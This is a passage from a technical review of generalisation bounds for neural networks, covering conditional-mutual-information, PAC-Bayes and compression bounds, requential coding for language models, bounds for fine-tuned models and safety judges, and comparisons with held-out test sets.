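### Replacing the range by the typical size

One reply is that the bound should use the root mean square of the loss differences, which is only of order ε, instead of the range, which is the largest they could be. The bound then has the same order as the gap, on average over the distributions that Yueksel uses in the proof.

This repairs the rate, but including the information now barely tightens the bound. The gap is an average of loss differences, so it can never exceed their root mean square, however much information there is about the coins. In the ridge experiments, that limit was only 12 to 13% above the gap. The information was also close to its maximum of one bit per pair, where it has almost no effect on the bound.

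Stability better explains the small gap. Replacing one training example moves the mean by at most 2/n, so it can barely change the model's predictions. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues likewise describe a problem in which bounds based on KL divergence fail and uniform stability succeeds. These examples count against the idea that information explains all generalisation, but stability can still explain why these learners generalise.

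### Projecting and blurring the model

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, instead show the observer a compressed, noisy version of the trained weights. They use a random matrix, drawn independently of the data, to reduce the d weights to k numbers, then add noise and map the result back to d dimensions. The bound adds a CMI term for the k noisy numbers to the amount by which the original model's generalisation gap exceeds the reconstructed model's.

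On the linear problem of Attias and colleagues, k = 1 is enough and gives a bound of 8LR/√n for every algorithm, distribution and d. Similar bounds hold for the strongly convex version and for Livni's problem, because the squared lengths cancel in the gap. One number is enough, even though it cannot describe a high-dimensional weight vector, because only the average gap over random matrices has to match. It does match, because the reconstructed vector equals the original on average and the part of the loss that affects the gap is linear.

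This refutes the claim that the CMI framework cannot produce the right rate on these problems. It explains less about why some learners succeed, because the bound holds for every learner, including those that learn nothing. Comparing the means directly gives a bound eight times smaller with much less work. For a broader family of problems that need not be convex, Sefidgaran and colleagues use k of order √n and obtain a slower rate of n^(−1/4).

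They also show that a model can have nearly the same gap without exposing its training data. With k proportional to ln n, the difference between the average gaps of the reconstructed and original models can be made as small as any chosen power of 1/n. An adversary who recognises a constant fraction of the training set must then be at least as likely to raise a false alarm as to succeed, even knowing the random matrix.

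This is consistent with the tracing theorem of Attias and colleagues, which requires weight vectors of bounded length. Reconstruction multiplies the squared length by roughly d/k. With 60,000 examples and d = n² ln n, a vector of length 1 can grow to a length of about 2,700. The compressed model is therefore a different kind of learner, and the original model still reveals just as much about its data.

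### Do real networks fall in this regime?

The lower bounds on information apply to the worst distribution in a family. In Yueksel's proof, the distributions have independent coordinates with biases close to zero, so they contain almost no signal. Photographs have strongly correlated pixels, and an image classifier does not need to be accurate on every possible distribution of signs. Yueksel leaves open whether a learner that is accurate on the whole family must reveal much about its training data on any single distribution chosen in advance. A theorem for one fixed distribution would be much closer to practice.

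The relevant dimension also depends on how the data vary, not only on the number of weights. If the coordinates in the ridge example have unequal variances, the same calculation replaces d by the square of the sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares, which is roughly the number of directions in which the data vary substantially. Li and Xu found that the features in the later layers of a network trained on 60,000 digits occupied a few dozen directions, far fewer than the number of examples. But for a whole network, the counterpart of z is closer to the gradient of one example's loss with respect to all the weights, and the early layers used many more directions.

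The choice of loss also matters, because a loss of 0 or 1 removes tiny differences. If a classifier mislabels 1% of its training images and 4% of new ones, the two losses in a pair differ at most 5% of the time. The loss differences then carry at most 0.05 bits per pair when the observer doesn't know the candidates, and Wang and Mao's bound is at most 0.26. Lu and colleagues list a further step that turns general losses into zeros and ones, and describe the resulting bound as exact. An information bound on the error rate can therefore be small even when the network's real-valued training loss reveals most of the coins.

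An experiment could test this directly by training the same architecture many times with different coin flips, at several sample sizes, and estimating the bits per pair in its loss differences. In Yueksel's regime, the estimate would stay roughly constant as long as the relevant dimension exceeded n. Outside that regime, it would fall in proportion to d/n. Repeating the measurement with noise on the losses would show whether the information lies in differences large enough to matter. The theorems concern a constant fraction of the training set, so attacks that identify some training examples of a deep network do not settle the question. A few unusual images would be easy to recognise even if the rest were not.

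## Which bounds give a useful number for real networks?

Bounds can be compared by how many training examples each needs before its value falls below 1. In 2022, Alireza Fathollah Pour and Hassan Ashtiani did this for sigmoid networks trained on MNIST, using several bounds based on covering numbers. They also proved a bound for networks that add Gaussian noise to the outputs of their units. This new bound needed fewer examples than the older ones even when the noise had a standard deviation of 10⁻²⁴⁰. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds such noise away, so the improvement came from the proof and not from any change in what the network computes.

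The same count is easy to make for the example network, which has 1.8 million weights. The norm-based rows use the network's initial weights and omit logarithms and unspecified constants.

| Bound | Value at 60,000 images | Images needed for a value of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting 32-bit weights | 18 | 20 million |
| Single cover of the weights | 19 | 22 million |
| Golowich and colleagues (Frobenius norms) | 35 | 74 million |
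| Neyshabur and colleagues (Frobenius norms) | 46 | 130 million |
| Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (spectral complexity) | 68 | 280 million |
| Koltchinskii and Panchenko (absolute weights) | 190 | 2.2 billion |
| Bartlett's 1996 theorem (absolute weights) | 9 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ |

Even the best row needs over 300 times as many images as MNIST contains. Lei and Xie's bound for networks with one hidden layer falls below 1 on real data, but for deep networks the useful numbers come from bounds that depend on the particular trained model.

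### The PAC-Bayes theorem

Most of these are PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). They apply to a distribution Q over networks, from which we draw a network at random to make a prediction. We also choose a prior distribution P before seeing the data. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give the standard form, which David McAllester proved and Andreas Maurer tightened. With probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

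average true error ≤ average training error + √( (D(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

where the averages are over networks drawn from Q, and D is the KL divergence.

The proof starts with a single network that does not depend on the data. Large gaps are so unlikely that the average of e^(2n × gap²) over training sets is at most 2√n. This stays true if we also average over networks drawn from P, because P does not depend on the data either. The average over P for our particular training set therefore exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. Otherwise, the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, with 2n × gap² as the function F, gives

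D(Q‖P) ≥ 2n × (average of gap² under Q) − ln(2√n/δ)

The square of the average gap is at most the average of the squared gap, and rearranging gives the theorem. The inequality holds for every Q at once, so Q may depend on the training data in any way.

The link to mutual information appears when we average over training sets. If training on the data S produces the distribution Q, then

average of D(Q‖P) = I(W;S) + D(average of Q ‖ P)

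The last term is zero when P is the average distribution of trained models. This prior is the best possible, and with it the average divergence equals I(W;S). We can't compute this prior because it depends on the unknown data distribution. Any other prior gives a larger average divergence, so a learner whose output carries a lot of information about its training data has a large PAC-Bayes bound on average, whatever the prior.

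PAC-Bayes bounds have two practical advantages. We can compute them from a single training run, and requiring high confidence loosens them only slightly. For 60,000 examples and a divergence of 100 nats, the theorem limits the gap to 0.03 with 95% confidence, compared with the 0.26 that Xu and Raginsky's bound gave for 100 nats of mutual information.

### Paying by the bit

If Q always picks the same network h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), which gives the bound where each function's complexity term depends on its own prior probability. To choose P, we fix a code that assigns each network a string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. A network with a b-bit code can then have prior probability 2^(−b), because these probabilities add up to at most 1. The complexity term becomes b × ln 2. The decoder, including the architecture, random seed and decompression program, adds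 nothing to b if we fix it before seeing the data. Anything chosen using the data must be in the code.

A gap of 0.1 with 60,000 examples allows only 2 × 60,000 × 0.1² = 1,200 nats, which is about 1,730 bits or 216 bytes. For the example network, that is a thousandth of a bit per weight.

The budget is larger when the training error is small, if we use a sharper version of the theorem. For a training error q and a true error p, let

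kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p))

The bound is the largest p for which kl(q‖p) is at most (D(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n. With no training errors, the bound is 0.1 when D(Q‖P) is about 6,300 nats, or 1.1 kilobytes. Lamb and colleagues used an equivalent formula and found it about 1.5 percentage points tighter on average than the square-root form.

### Early numbers for image classifiers

In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy trained a network with 600 hidden units and about 471,000 weights to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using 55,000 MNIST images. They replaced each weight with a Gaussian distribution and adjusted the means and variances to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. The prior was a Gaussian centred on the random initial weights, and the KL divergence from it was about 5,100 nats. The bound on the error was 16%, while the measured error was about 3% for a network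 with weights drawn from the adjusted distributions. The square-root form of the bound would have given about 24%. On random labels, the same procedure gave a bound of 135%.

Wenda Zhou and co-authors applied the compression approach to ImageNet in 2018. They removed many of the weights of MobileNet, a small convolutional network, and rounded the rest to a few shared values. After a deduction for the noise that the weights can tolerate, the network's effective size was about 350 kilobytes, or 1.5 nats for each of the 1.28 million training images. The resulting bound on the error rate was 96.5%, which is below the 99.9% of random guessing among 1,000 categories but far too high to certify a classifier for use.

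Harutyunyan and colleagues computed conditional mutual information from a model's predictions and reported a non-vacuous estimate of the bound with very little data. A network with 3 million parameters, trained on 75 MNIST images of 4s and 9s, had a test error of 9%, and the estimated bound was 22%. The estimate needs 75 further images and many training runs. If one network is tested on those 75 images and makes 7 mistakes, its error is at most about 17% with 95% confidence.

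### Language models trained from scratch

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word, part of a word or a single character. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Tokens in a text depend on each other, so a bound for independent examples doesn't apply. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, use a bound that Marc Finzi and co-authors published in 2025. After a slight smoothing of the model's predictions, the expected loss is at most

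training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2) × √C

where V is the number of possible tokens, C is the description length in nats divided by the number of training tokens (plus a small confidence term), and Σ is smaller when the loss is more predictable.

The "expected loss" here is the loss on a fresh draw of each next token, given the training text that precedes it. The theorem therefore limits how far the model has memorised particular continuations, but it doesn't cover new text whose contexts are unlike those in the training text.

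Finzi and co-authors obtained their bounds by rounding the trained weights to 4 bits. Developers often train with about 20 tokens per weight, so 4-bit weights take up 0.2 bits, or 0.14 nats, per training token. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the generalisation gap allowed by the bound is then at least 2.0 nats, compared with a loss of 10.8 nats for uniform guessing. The number of bits per training token stays the same if the data grow in proportion to the model, but if the data are fixed, it grows in proportion to the number of weights, even when the larger model predicts better.

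Qiu and colleagues avoid this by encoding the training process instead of the weights. An older method, prequential coding, sends the training data, using the partly trained model to compress each batch, so the receiver can repeat the training. Each token adds the model's loss on that token to the code length, so the code keeps growing even when the model has nothing left to learn from the data.

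In requential coding, the certified model is a student, and a teacher with the same architecture and starting point trains on real data. At each step, the sender and receiver use a shared random seed to generate the same list of candidate batches from the student's current distribution. The sender picks one by a rule that makes it a fair sample from the teacher's distribution, and sends only its position in the list. The student trains on that batch, and the receiver repeats the update on its own copy. The average message length per batch is close to the divergence of the teacher from the student, in bits, so it is almost zero when the two agree. For example, if the teacher gives heads a 90% probability and the student gives it 50%, a large batch of coin tosses takes about 0.53 bits per toss, whereas coding the tosses themselves with the student's distribution takes 1 bit per toss.

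A bound only requires the code to exist, so nobody has to run this search, which would take a number of candidates exponential in the divergence. Qiu and colleagues instead sample directly from the teacher and add up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. The length of the code is random, but they estimate that it stays within 1% of the reported figure with 99% confidence in a typical run.

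The experiments used transformers with 1.7 million to 247 million weights, trained on web pages split into 96 kinds of character. With 2 billion training characters at every size, the bound on the loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the models grew, compared with 4.56 for uniform guessing. When the training data instead grew with the model, at 20 characters per weight, the certified gap for the largest model was 0.26 nats. By the formula above, that model's description must take less than half a bit per weight. Storing each weight in 4 bits would give a certified gap of at least 1.16 nats.

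Qiu and colleagues found that larger models reach the same loss with fewer bits, as do ensembles that average the predictions of up to eight models. Larger models learn more from each sample, which leaves less for the teacher to correct. These results are good evidence that a model can grow without becoming more complex in the sense that matters for the bound.

### Bounds that count only an adaptation

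If the decoder already contains a pretrained model, the code only has to describe how training changed it. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) applied this to Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights, in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. In this kind of training, the model generates answers and gets a reward when a program confirms that an answer is right, for example by checking that code passes its tests.

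A language model samples its text at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers used in sampling as part of the input, drawn from a fixed distribution. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the weights, so the usual argument applies.

They trained a teacher with *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the pretrained weights frozen and adds a trainable low-rank matrix to each weight matrix. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher. For each of 249 weight matrices, the student adjusts only 16 numbers, which scale fixed random changes to that matrix. Rounded to five levels, all 3,984 numbers together take at most a kilobyte. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. The last column of the table was calculated with their formula at 95% confidence.

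| Task | Prompts | Description of the update | Guarantee below measured accuracy by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.4 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the model's accuracy before this training. For database queries, a separate calculation from the three-valued training reward gives an accuracy of 0.04 before training and 0.64 after, with a guarantee of 0.56. The model therefore learned something in training that carries over to new prompts of the same kind.

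Lamb and colleagues compress even further. Their safety judges are language models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Their most compact method trains as few as one number per layer, and all layers share one scale for rounding. For a model with 32 layers, one 2-bit number per layer plus a 16-bit scale makes 80 bits, or 10 bytes. The table gives error rates for their 8-billion-weight Qwen3Guard judge, also at 95% confidence.

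| Benchmark | Examples | Guarantee, compact judge | Test error, compact judge | Test error, standard LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0% | 15.8% | 9.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 26.5% | 14.3% | 10.7% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8% | 15.1% | 11.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9% | 16.2% | 14.1% |

On the largest benchmark, the guarantee is less than a point above the measured error, which is unusually tight for a generalisation bound. Standard LoRA judges make fewer mistakes on all four benchmarks, but their bounds are vacuous on all four. On BeaverTails, the LoRA judges' descriptions take between 0.8 million and 28 million bits.

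### Does the bound cover the network people use?

Almost all of these numbers apply to a modified model. Dziugaite and Roy certify a network with random weights, Qiu and colleagues certify the student rather than the teacher, and Lamb and colleagues certify a worse judge than a developer would probably deploy. As Nagarajan and Kolter suspect, the modification may remove the part that makes the original hard to explain.

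Bazinet and colleagues bound the error of the unmodified network using a surrogate, as Negrea and colleagues did for linear regression. Whenever the original network makes a mistake, either the surrogate also makes a mistake or the two disagree, so the original's error is at most the surrogate's error plus the rate of disagreement. The disagreement rate can be measured on unlabelled images, as long as they were not used to build either network. They applied this method to a convolutional network on MNIST and to ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, and obtained bounds that hold with 99% confidence.

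| Bound on the error of the unmodified network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-based | 3.1 × 10⁸ % | 3.8 × 10²¹ % |
| Based on a partition of the inputs | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Surrogate with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Surrogate with a compression bound | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Measured test error | 0.5% | 5.8% |

This reply is convincing for certification, since the guarantee now covers the network that training produced. It is weaker as an explanation, because the bound does not include the complexity of the original network. On CIFAR-10, the compressed surrogate has a guarantee of 20%, and disagreement with the original adds about 15 points. The method does not explain why the original agrees with its surrogate on new images.

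The modification matters less if people use models modified in this way. Qiu and colleagues point out that developers increasingly train language models on the outputs of other models. If a model is trained the way their student is, the code describes the model itself, not an approximation to it.

### What pretraining leaves out of the count

A description of 10 bytes is possible because the pretrained judge can already do most of the task, and its billions of weights are part of the prior, so they don't count towards the description length. The bound is still valid because, as Lamb and colleagues note, the pretrained model must be independent of the sample used for the bound, but not of the distribution behind it. A model pretrained on a lot of text about unsafe requests can therefore serve as a good prior.

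However, it is hard to check that the prior is independent of the sample. Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware that their benchmarks were in the pretrained models' training data. Zhu and colleagues use public collections of mathematics, programming and database problems that appeared about a year before Qwen3.5. If pretraining included some of the same problems with their answers, the prior would depend on the sample and the guarantee would fail.

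Bazinet and colleagues pretrained their CIFAR-10 surrogates on 50% to 70% of the training set and computed the bound on data not used for pretraining. After pretraining, the PAC-Bayes surrogate moved only 1.6 nats from its prior, and the compressed surrogate improved little or not at all. Because the complexity term is so small, the bound is nearly a test-set bound for the pretrained network.

Bounds on an adaptation are still useful in practice for telling whether fine-tuning has learned a skill or memorised its prompts. But they cannot explain why pretraining generalises, which is the larger puzzle. Requential coding addresses that puzzle because the student starts from random weights and the code length includes everything it learns.

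### The comparison with a test set

A held-out set usually gives a tighter bound for a more accurate model. The table applies Hoeffding's inequality to the test errors above, using the same confidence level in each row as the original guarantee.

| Task | PAC-Bayes or compression guarantee | Held-out guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | error at most 28.1% | at most 7.4%, if someone labels the 9,000 images used to measure disagreement |
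| Safety judge on BeaverTails | error at most 16.9% (compact) | at most 15% (standard LoRA), with the 33,396 test examples |
| Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics | within 10.9 points of the measured accuracy | within 2 points, with 4,096 unused prompts |

The last row counts most against the claim that these bounds save data. Zhu and colleagues estimate the student's accuracy on a random 4,096 of the training prompts, and their formula adds 2.2 points for doing so. Fresh prompts would take the same computation and need no compression term. Plenty were available, since a training run used only 12,800 of the 456,285 prompts (200 steps of 64). Zhu and colleagues prove that a model chosen independently of the evaluation prompts needs no compression term, and they use this result to test each student on the other three tasks.

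Lamb and colleagues defend their bound as an explanation of generalisation because it gets tighter as the description gets shorter, whereas a held-out guarantee does not depend on the description. But their bound would do this whether or not shorter descriptions caused better generalisation, because its formula contains the description length. The standard LoRA judges have by far the longest descriptions, yet the lowest test errors.

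They also tested using the bound to choose between versions of the compact judge. Choosing the version with the best bound gave an average test error of 21.7%, compared with 20.9% for choosing the version with the lowest error on a held-out tenth of the data. The bound did almost as well without holding out any data.

### Explanation or certification

A short description guarantees a small generalisation gap, but a network with a long description can also have a small gap. Showing that compressibility explains generalisation would require evidence that the gap changes with description length when training loss is held fixed. For example, one could train models of several widths to the same training loss and rank them by description length before measuring their test loss.

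Repeated data may be an even better test. When a model sees each token only once, its loss on a batch just before training on it already measures performance on unseen data, so there is little gap to explain. With repetition, the model can start to memorise. Qiu and colleagues trained a model for many passes over the same 100 million tokens. Their bound was lowest after about one pass, because from then on the complexity term grew faster than the training loss fell. If the test loss stops improving at about the same point across different models and data sets, the description length does track overfitting. If the test loss keeps falling for many more passes, the bound is only a loose upper limit.

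One known reason requential coding is loose here is that the code only grows during training, so its length still includes information that the model later forgets. A code that dropped this information would make the test fairer.

A proof that ordinary training on realistic data stores far more than n nats of information about the sample in the weights would also rule the explanation out. The average divergence from any prior is at least I(W;S), so no prior could then give a useful bound for the unmodified network. Livni and others have proved lower bounds of this form, but nobody has proved one for a network trained on photographs or text. Nobody has proved an upper bound close to the measured generalisation gap for such a network either.
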